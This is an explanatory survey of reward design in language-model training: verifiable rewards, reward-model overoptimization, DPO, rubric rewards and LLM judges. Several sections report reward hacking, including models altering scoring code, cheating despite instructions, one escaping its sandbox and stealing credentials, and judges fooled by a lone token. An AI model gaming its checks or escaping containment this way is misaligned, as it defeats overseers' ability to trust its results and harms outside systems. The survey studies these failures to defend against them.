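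The experiments suggest that ordinary RLVR mainly makes models more reliable at what they can sometimes do already, and that it loses some rare solutions. It can extend what a model can do when training produces at least a few successes to build on. For someone who asks a question once, going from one success in 1,000 tries to nine in ten is as good as a new ability. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most of the papers responding to them used models with 8 billion or fewer, so these results don't establish a limit on what much larger training runs can achieve.

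### What RLVR keeps of the bet

Like training with a learned reward model, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses reinforcement learning against a score. But nobody compares answers, and the score comes from a verifier instead of a model that has learned to predict people's judgments.

People still supply the goal in RLVR, which is used for tasks where they can write it down directly as reference answers, tests or theorem statements. Christiano and colleagues turned to human comparisons in 2017 because nobody could do that for tasks like cleaning a table.

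These choices are separate from the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used GRPO with rewards from a learned model trained on labels from automatic answer checks, which kept B and C and dropped only A.

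## Can models still cheat when the reward comes from a program?

Yes, models can still cheat. A verifier is a hand-written reward, like the CoastRunners score, and language models have exploited such programs in training and in tests. Replacing a learned reward model with a program removes the model's errors but introduces the program's own. With a learned reward model, true quality tends to rise for a while and then decline as training continues, whereas training with a verifier can withstand many random errors but collapse because of one that the policy learns to trigger.

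### Measuring overoptimization

It is hard to see when optimization has gone too far, because asking people to rate answers throughout training costs too much. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score.

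They optimized in two ways: with PPO, and by keeping the best of $n$ answers by the small model's score. Either way, the small model's score kept climbing while the true score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. The true reward $R$ then followed these formulas closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

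The number $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how fast they erode. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength $\beta$ in RLHF and DPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then checked that it held for values up to 60,000.

With larger reward models, optimization could go further before the true reward began to fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size, and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. If $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak of the true reward from a distance of about 2.7 to about 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

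Less intuitively, a policy five times larger did not overoptimize any sooner, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which RLHF relies on to prevent overoptimization, worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that the penalty result might depend on their settings.

They suspected two causes. Some high scores are partly luck, so the true gain falls short of the predicted one. Under simple assumptions, luck alone would never make quality go down, so they blamed the decline mainly on answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers longer than any in the data.

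More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence from the reference model. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization buys nothing and may do harm. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 12 percent.

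Neither experiment measures the gap between what raters choose and what they want, because both treated the labeling model as correct by definition. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object would have counted as a success. Gao and colleagues also noted that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

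### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding learned rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models in reasoning training. DeepSeek's researchers had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

Training the final DeepSeek-R1 still required a reward model for general questions. To build one for helpfulness, the researchers had an earlier DeepSeek model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the overall lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not simply favor long ones. Even so, in a supplementary experiment, the reward rose as training against this model went on, while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming competition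 site. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage. By comparison, R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

The experiment is weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues' curves because it is a single plot with no comparison run. The reward model also learned from questions that didn't require reasoning, and it scored only the final text, not the reasoning before it. The drop in programming skill might mean that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, as DeepSeek believes, or only that it was losing a skill this reward did nothing to maintain. Gao and colleagues could tell these apart because they had a true score for the same answers.

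In *Nature*, Guo and colleagues argue that, as training progresses, a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit than one assigned by fixed rules. They add that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, so scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks remains an open problem.

### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate scorer to exploit, and its inventors had wondered what overoptimization would look like without one. Some of them tested this a year later. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and the margin loss from SLiC-HF, each with seven penalty strengths, so that some policies drifted much further from the starting model than others. They measured true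 quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

Quality again rose and then fell as drift increased. With a weak penalty, most policies peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO was more stable, as its finite target would suggest, and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the DPO results well, but a plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the match doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

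The mechanism probably differs between RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, the policy keeps generating new answers and drifts toward those the reward model overrates. Basic DPO never scores a new answer, but its preference pairs cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, and many different policies fit them equally well. In Xu and colleagues' extreme case, some of these policies mostly write an answer nobody has judged. Such gaps in the data affect the policy directly in DPO, whereas in RLHF they affect it by first distorting the reward model.

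Developers also lack a good warning sign. For DPO and the margin loss, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted summary quality well. The falling probability of preferred answers, the displacement effect that worried Razin and colleagues, was not a clear signal either, because summaries improved up to a point as it fell and then got worse. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. Rafailov and colleagues did not have the computing power to test larger models.

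### Cheating a program

A policy can sometimes cheat even when a program computes the reward, either by interfering with the code around the compiler or by passing the tests without doing the task. The usual argument for verifiers is still true, since a policy cannot earn reward from a compiler through flattery.

METR, which evaluates what AI agents can do, found such cheating when it tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, by altering scoring code or finding the stored answer that its work would be compared with. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in roughly 30 percent of runs, and on one task it eventually cheated every time. One possible reason is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks were also harder.

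The program steering the boat in CoastRunners had no information that it was supposed to finish the race, but ignorance of the user's intention is not a good explanation for o3's cheating. When METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered no 10 times out of 10, though on some other tasks it consistently maintained that it had done what the user wanted. Instructions not to cheat had almost no effect. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. People who did the same tasks could earn money for a high score, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

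These were tests, not training, so o3 received no reward for its scores. METR infers that o3 had learned to cheat in training environments that resembled these tests.

Newer models still cheat. In 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an Anthropic agent in that study that exploited loopholes even though its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds.

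Developers also publish some cheating rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes that covers the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, gives its cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5 percent in one condition and 20.0 percent in another. Those were the lowest rates of any model in the comparison. These figures describe what a model does when it cannot pass honestly, so they aren't comparable to METR's 0.7 percent, which comes from tasks that people can do.

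An experiment at Anthropic links cheating in training to worse behavior elsewhere. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model in the company's Opus class on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat on them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it then broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off system it was supposed to stay in, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

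The model misbehaved when there was a grader to satisfy. In evaluations without a clear grader, or where bad behavior would not have raised the score, it seemed well aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself or sabotage research. Ordinary alignment tests therefore gave little hint of the problem, which makes it hard to catch. The researchers chose the environments because they were exploitable, so the result doesn't show how often normal training produces this behavior. They think it plausibly represents a training run whose developers had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

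### Which errors do damage

Most verifier errors do little harm by comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns the reward with probability $1-\rho^-$ and an incorrect one with probability $\rho^+$. GRPO compares answers with one another, so what matters is the difference:

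$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

As long as $J$ is positive, training should still push the policy in the right direction, only more slowly. With errors of 40 percent in both directions, $J$ is 0.2. In one of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still went from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 percent of the questions had reversed rewards.

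A policy can learn to exploit a verifier's errors when they follow a pattern. In controlled arithmetic tasks, researchers made a verifier accept any answer containing a particular word. The policy learned to write the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a sound verifier. With a different trigger word, accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. Training reinforces a trigger only if the policy produces it by chance often enough and gains enough reward from it, which is why the same verifier can look safe with one model and fail with another.

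In the worst case in the review, the policy could overwrite its evaluator, and one small model ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems. In a milder case, weak unit tests inflated a model's training reward but hardly changed its accuracy on other problems.

In most of these studies, researchers can only infer cheating from tests they run later. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures it more directly by choosing tasks whose rules can be written as executable code, so the true reward is known for every answer. It damages the verifier in seven ways, one stage at a time. Training on one of the damaged versions lowered the true reward in every replication, compared with training on the exact reward, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them. A second version that was also too lenient did more harm.

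### A bad check and a missing one

Two problems can produce a high reward for unwanted work. An imperfect verifier fails to check something its author meant it to check, such as whether a program handles an empty list, and better tests fix that. An unverified goal is something people want that the verifier was never meant to check. In that case, the answer can be wrong for the person who asked even when the verifier works as designed.

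One example from Gupta and Joshi's review falls between the two. The task was to work out a general rule from labeled examples, but the checker tested only the predicted labels. Models trained on it often listed the labels one by one without stating a rule, and one model did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. The checker made no mistakes about labels. The researchers could also have tested the rule on new examples, but nobody had written that check.

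Proof checkers don't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, and this gap also causes trouble in practice. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks found 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove.

It is hard to imagine a complete check for some goals. A reward for a correct final answer in mathematics does not depend on whether the reasoning was sound, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* points out that checks on outcomes cannot show how a model reached its answer. DeepSeek ran into a version of this problem when R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. For the final model, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. On a smaller model, this kept the language stable, with about the same results in mathematics and slightly worse results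 in programming. But the new reward is another hand-written proxy, because DeepSeek wanted reasoning that people can read, and a model can write unreadable text in a single language.

Learned reward models have the same two problems, as the Pong agent showed for the first and the robot hand for the second. In principle, though, a person comparing two answers can object to anything about them, while a verifier checks only what its author thought of.

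### Are programs easier to repair?

Defenders of verifiers can answer that a program can at least be inspected. When a check goes wrong, an engineer can find the faulty line and change it. Fixing a neural reward model instead means collecting more comparisons and training it again, with the slow returns that Aouad and colleagues measured.

The defense holds up well for answer matching, where checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics they are right at least 99 percent of the time when they accept an answer, but they recognize only 86 to 93 percent of the correct ones. In Gupta and Joshi's review, one audit compared four configurations of common checkers on answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest accepted 53.8 percent and the most lenient 95.2 percent. In one configuration, stray spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures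 counted. Such faults are easy to find, because a program can generate thousands of equivalent answers, and easy to fix. In one study, repairing wrong rejections raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Unit tests err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks. The obvious fix is to add more tests, but when language models wrote them, 61.9 percent of the new tests were defective and rejected even the correct patch. A careful engineer would write better tests, but at greater expense.

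Training logs may not reveal an exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that reward and correctness can move in opposite directions. Suppose the verifier accepts 50 percent of a policy's answers and 10 percent of those are wrong, so 45 percent of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 80 percent but half of those are wrong, the reward has risen while the share of correct answers has fallen to 40 percent.

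They then prove that no monitor can reliably detect this cheating from the training record alone. They compare two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every answer it accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The policy trains only on the verifier's decisions, so training and its records are identical in both worlds. A monitor that sees only the record must therefore respond the same way in both, and will either miss the cheating in one or raise a false alarm in the other. Limiting how far the policy may drift doesn't guarantee a solution either.

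Outside information about which accepted answers are correct does help. Moya and colleagues designed a correction to the training updates that uses such audits on only some of the answers. In their experiments, including one with a language model, it reduced the number of wrong answers the verifier accepted and increased the number of correct ones. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, which is unrealistic for mathematics checkers, but the argument about identical records doesn't depend on that assumption.

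The defense is right about repairing flaws but too optimistic about detecting them, and it weakens as tasks get longer. METR found that even when a program computes the score, telling a clever optimization from a cheat can take expert knowledge. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehavior.

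METR advises against relying on penalties for the policy whenever a second model catches it cheating, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor cannot detect. It suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring code, which removes the opportunity to cheat without teaching the policy to hide its cheating. This fix is possible only when the reward comes from code that someone can patch.

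## What supplies the reward when no program can check the answer?

For writing, advice, safety and other open-ended work, another language model usually judges the policy's answers, and the training software turns its judgments into rewards. This evaluator is a learned scorer, so most of these methods keep part B of the reward-modeling bet. Fewer keep part A, people's comparisons, because the evaluator's labels or criteria often come from yet another model.

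| Evaluator | What it reads | What it returns | Source of its standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic reward model | A prompt and an answer | A number | People's comparisons |
| Reward model trained on AI labels | A prompt and an answer | A number | A language model's comparisons |
| Generative reward model | A prompt and one or more answers | A written assessment, then scores or a choice | Preference labels from people or models |
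| Rubric reward | A prompt, an answer and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, or one overall score | The criteria, which people or models write |
| Evaluator trained on the policy's own answers | A prompt, the policy's answers and sometimes a reference answer | Reasoning, then a score | A teacher model's scores |
| Reference grader | A question, an answer and a reference answer | Correct or incorrect | The reference answer |

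### AI-labeled preference pairs

The smallest change to the classic recipe is to replace the people who compare answers with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to choose the less harmful of two answers. Anthropic then trained an ordinary reward model on these preference pairs, together with human comparisons for helpfulness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, credit this work with introducing written principles for language models.

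DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness follows the same pattern and was trained on 66,000 AI-labeled pairs. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had the same architecture as the policy, plus an output layer that returns a single number. The safety reward model learned to separate safe from unsafe answers without pairs, using 106,000 prompts with answers labeled under written guidelines.

This approach keeps part B and drops most of part A. People still have some influence through the principles, but the labeling model decides whatever they leave open. Its mistakes then pass into the reward model, as the raters' mistake about the robot hand did in 2017.

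### Generative reward models

A classic reward model returns a number without a reason. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment first and then gives a score or a choice. DeepSeek-GRM, built by Liu and colleagues, reads a prompt and any number of answers. It writes principles for judging answers to that prompt, uses them to critique the answers, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. Software then extracts the scores from the text.

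The judge trains on ordinary preference data. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, it samples several assessments of the same answers, and GRPO trains it with a reward of 1 for each assessment that scores the labeled best answer strictly highest and −1 for the rest. If the label favors the second of two answers, scores of 6 and 8 earn 1, while scores of 8 and 6, or a tie at 7, earn −1. The reward doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula or depend on the size of the gap between scores. This method applies RLVR to the judge, with the stored label as the correct answer.

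Good principles can help a lot. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, picked the better answer 59.1 percent of the time without principles and 64.0 percent with principles it wrote itself. With principles the researchers had filtered to keep those that led to correct verdicts, it reached 68.0 percent. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and less than 2 points from the filtered ones.

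Written assessments also vary from one sample to the next, so a developer can collect many and add up the scores. A classic reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds on the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, with four tests of how often an evaluator picks the better answer:

| Evaluator | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
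|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best half of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With a single assessment, the average gain is only 1.3 points, and the classic model is about 7 points better at recognizing correct answers to checkable questions. The larger gains require generating 32 times as much text. The last row also relies on a classic reward model, which Liu and colleagues trained to predict which assessments were right so they could discard the worse half. They did not train a policy against DeepSeek-GRM, so the experiment tests only judging and doesn't show how well a policy trained with such a judge would do.

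Training a judge only on its final verdict can make it better at picking the winner but worse at judging individual criteria. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. Their judge reads two answers, writes its own criteria, decides which answer is better on each criterion and then picks a winner. Rewarding it only for picking the right winner raised the accuracy of its final choices from 72.8 to 74.9 percent. The accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, measured against references that a language model had compiled from human feedback. This reward does not prevent a judge from picking the longer answer and then writing reasons to match.

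STEP-GRM adds a second small model that evaluates one criterion at a time without access to the overall verdict. The judge earns extra reward when its verdict on a criterion agrees with this model's. The judge also receives good rubrics during training, but not afterwards. Accuracy rose to 65.8 percent on the separate criteria and to 76.7 percent on the final choice.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *RM-OPD* that a judge trained on mathematics picked the better solution 96.4 percent of the time, but that adding comparisons of code and safety to its training lowered this to 92.6 percent. A single reward for the verdict doesn't show which parts of the reasoning to keep. The researchers instead trained a specialist judge for each field, then trained one model to match the specialists token by token, which improved the average by about 5 percent over mixed training.

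In Chen and colleagues' comparison of published evaluators, neither classic nor generative reward models were clearly better. The best classic model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 93.8 on RewardBench and 67.3 on RM-Bench. STEP-GRM, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, scored 87.2 and 75.7. Averaged over both benchmarks, STEP-GRM scored slightly higher than the classic model, but all eight generative models from other groups scored lower.

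Generative reward models keep part B, and they also keep part A when people labeled the data. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) went beyond comparisons and had annotators check every sentence of an answer. The annotators labeled agreement with the supporting documents separately from factual correctness and gave a short reason, and the judge learned to work through the same steps. The two labels can differ. For example, if a user asks when George Orwell wrote *1984* and a document gives its publication year as 1949, the answer that he wrote it in 1949 agrees with the document but is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948.

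This judge scored 0.34 at finding incorrect sentences, measured by F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. A judge trained on sentence labels without the intermediate steps scored 0.32, and one trained on whole-answer labels scored 0.26. None of these scores is high. Fewer than 1 in 7 items in the data were wrong. Further reinforcement learning made the judge worse when it rewarded only correctness, but not when it also rewarded judging agreement with the documents and catching errors.

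### Rubric rewards

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging an answer, an idea that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace to educational testing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a reward with a weighted average:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. With one criterion, such as "matches the reference answer", the formula reduces to RLVR.

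One study built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. OpenAI models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question from a reference answer and sorted them into four categories with fixed weights. GPT-4o-mini judged responses against the rubrics, and its judgments supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO.

This example adapts one of their questions, whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and keeps one criterion from each category. The four answers are invented. Answer 1 is correct and well explained, and answer 2 is the single word "ethanol". Answer 3 gives a detailed explanation but chooses benzene. Answer 4 repeats answer 1 and adds more examples and several false statements about other chemicals.

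| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that ethanol dissolves it better (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Discusses the properties of the acid and the solvents (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives further examples (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids treating the acid as an ionic compound (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
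| Weight earned, out of 2.9 | | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| GRPO advantage | | +0.63 | −0.97 | −0.97 | +1.31 |

The bare correct answer and the elaborate wrong one earn the same reward. Training reinforces Answer 4 most strongly because no criterion covers its false statements.

Gunjal and colleagues found that training on rubrics worked better than training on a judge's overall score. They tested policies on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians. A policy trained on a judge's score from 1 to 10 got 23.9 percent, or 31.7 percent if the judge could see a reference answer. Training on rubrics written by a model gave 35.9 percent if the model had seen the reference answer and 32.0 percent if it hadn't. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8 percent. The details of the weighting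 mattered little. In a separate test, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent.

HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so it favors a policy trained on them. Better evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the best rubric method beat the plain judge by a relative 7 percent. That method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead of adding up weights.

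None of these comparisons involved a classic reward model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) supplies that test. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters looked at answers of varying quality to each instruction and listed the ways they could fail, as yes-or-no questions with importance weights. The same model then scored two answers from the policy on every item, 25 times over, and a program helped with items that code could check. The better answer of each pair became the preferred one, and DPO did the training. The researchers kept only the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on some item. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other labelers worked on answers from the same policy:

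| Source of the labels | IFEval (checkable format instructions) | InFoBench (open-ended instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork, a classic reward model (27 billion parameters) | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM, a classic reward model (8 billion) | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| The 72-billion judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| The same judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

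The last two rows used the same judge, so the difference between them comes from the checklist. The paper's title is too strong, though, because the Skywork reward model beat the checklists by a large margin on AlpacaEval's general chat questions. Checklists seem to work best when the user's request contains explicit requirements.

With rubrics, a general-purpose language model does the scoring using written criteria. This is a weaker form of part B, because people can inspect the criteria and the learned network only applies them. Part A mostly disappears, since the criteria come from reference answers, experts or a model's list of possible failures.

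Preference comparisons can still supply the criteria for a reward. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) had a model list 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each of 1,000 preference pairs, then merged thousands of these into about 20 reusable criteria. Some criteria distinguished the answers in a pair but didn't predict which one people preferred. Length, for instance, can differ in many pairs even though the longer answer wins only about half the time. Dropping such criteria raised the accuracy with which judges using the rubric predicted preferences from 65.0 to 68.6 percent.

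### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

Policies do learn to write like answer 4. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions with the standard rubric reward. Its answers came to cover more of the rubric, but they also became longer and less accurate. With GPT-5.4 judging without the rubric, the trained model's answers beat the original model's only 10.6 percent of the time, and 22.1 percent of the time on HealthBench.

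Rubrics can encourage padding partly because they mostly reward what a response includes. In RubricHub, the collection Ryu and colleagues used, 90.2 percent of criteria reward the presence of something and 8.6 percent reward its absence, so a policy can keep adding material with almost no risk of a lower score. Researchers training models with checklists saw a version of this in 2025, when some models began writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer. They added a universal item, with the maximum weight, against irrelevant or excessive material.

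Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific tasks with weak and strong judges, then evaluated them with a panel of stronger models. The gains from weak judges did not carry over to the panel. Policies trained with strong judges exploited the judges' errors less, but their answers still became more complete while losing accuracy, concision, relevance and overall quality. Even a perfect judge rewards the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. Both this study and Ryu and colleagues' used language models for the final grading, and those models may make the same mistakes as the judges used in training. The same effect could explain Gunjal and colleagues' gains on HealthBench, though their gains on multiple-choice questions are harder to explain this way.

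Ryu and colleagues' fix, called FORK, also scores how much of the answer deserves to be there. A language model splits the answer into units of about a sentence and decides whether each is necessary and factually correct. Precision is the share of units that are both. Each criterion has a fixed amount of credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point earns less per sentence. The reward combines precision $P$ with the old rubric score $R$, and with equal weight on both it is

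$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose answer 1 has four sentences, all necessary and correct, and answer 4 has ten sentences, only four of which are necessary and correct. Their rewards become 0.95 and 0.57, which reverses their order. In the experiments, the policy's win rate against its starting model rose from 10.6 to 68.0 percent on the medical questions and from 22.1 to 74.1 percent on HealthBench. Rubric coverage was about the same, and answers were 2.6 times shorter. The weak point is the new judgment of whether a sentence is necessary, on which the candidate judges agreed only moderately with stronger models.

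Other exploits take advantage of the judge's preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness as examples, and provides a testbed in which researchers give the judge a known bias and observe how the policy learns to exploit it. Roy and colleagues searched for exploits directly by having a model try to write answers that met each criterion's wording but violated its purpose. These attempts succeeded 46.4 percent of the time, and 36.0 percent after the researchers rewrote the criteria. Rubrics on which different judges agreed were not reliably harder to exploit.

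### Evaluators trained on the policy's own answers

A fixed evaluator may not have been trained on answers like the ones the policy writes. *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes RLLM, a method from Meta that trains the evaluator on the policy's own answers. The researchers sample these answers before the policy's own training begins, and a teacher model scores them. The evaluator reads the prompt and the answer, sometimes with a reference answer, then reasons and gives a score. It is trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 when its score matches the teacher's and 0 otherwise. The policy then trains against the finished evaluator, with the same objective as RLHF.

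The researchers trained three evaluators with 32 billion parameters, one on answers from the policy itself, one on answers from a weaker model and one on answers from a stronger model. All three became more accurate on their own kind of data, but only the evaluator trained on the policy's answers led to a better policy. This casts doubt on using benchmarks such as RewardBench to predict which evaluator will train a policy well.

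On instruction following, RLLM matched or beat training against a classic reward model, with its best results on hard prompts. It also beat rule-based verifiers on mathematics when the training questions had answers that were hard to check automatically. But the RLLM evaluator had 32 billion parameters and the classic reward model had 8 billion, so some of the advantage may come from size. Evaluator size did matter within RLLM, where an evaluator as small as the 1.7-billion-parameter policy got no benefit from the special training. The method has therefore worked with an evaluator far more capable than the policy, but part D of the bet concerns tasks that the evaluator can't judge unaided.

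RLLM keeps parts B and C in full. It drops A, since the evaluator learns from another model's scores.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, still use comparisons as training data but train two parts of the evaluator in turn. In their system, Rubric-ARM, one network writes a rubric for a prompt, and a second network, the judge, reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers and picks the better answer. The network being trained earns a reward of 1 if the judge's choice matches the label in a preference dataset, so a good rubric is one that leads the judge to the labelled choice. The judge trains first while the rubric writer stays fixed, then they swap, because training both at once would keep changing what each has to adapt to.

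Rubric-ARM can then be used to train the policy. It can label pairs of new answers for DPO, discarding any pair on which its verdict changes when the answers switch places. It can also supply a reward directly, by comparing each new answer with the one the policy writes when it always picks its most likely next token. The comparison runs in both orders, so the reward is 0, one half or 1.

Xu and colleagues report that Rubric-ARM outperformed strong judges by an average of 4.7 percent across nine benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' later comparison, however, it ranked last among the generative models, largely because it chose the better answer in only 59.3 percent of safety comparisons. Its final training used general-purpose data, which may explain the gap. Rubric-ARM retains both A and B, although its initial fine-tuning data include UltraFeedback, which has AI-written labels.

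### Is a model that compares answers with a reference a verifier?

DeepSeek needed to select correct solutions for the supervised stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, but rules could not check all of them. For some questions, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and had it analyze the new answer before judging it correct or incorrect. They called this a generative reward model, though many others would call it a verifier, since there is a right answer and the model only has to recognize it.

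The reference answer determines what counts as correct before training starts, as in answer matching. The language model supplies no preferences, and A has no role. But the grader is still a neural network reading free text, and it makes the mistakes of one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many strong language models, acting as judges, accepted answers that consisted only of an opening word such as "Solution" or a single colon, even when they had a reference answer to compare with. A program that looks for a number would have rejected the colon. Fine-tuning judges on such examples reduced the problem, and the paper recommends leaving the question out of the judge's input where possible.

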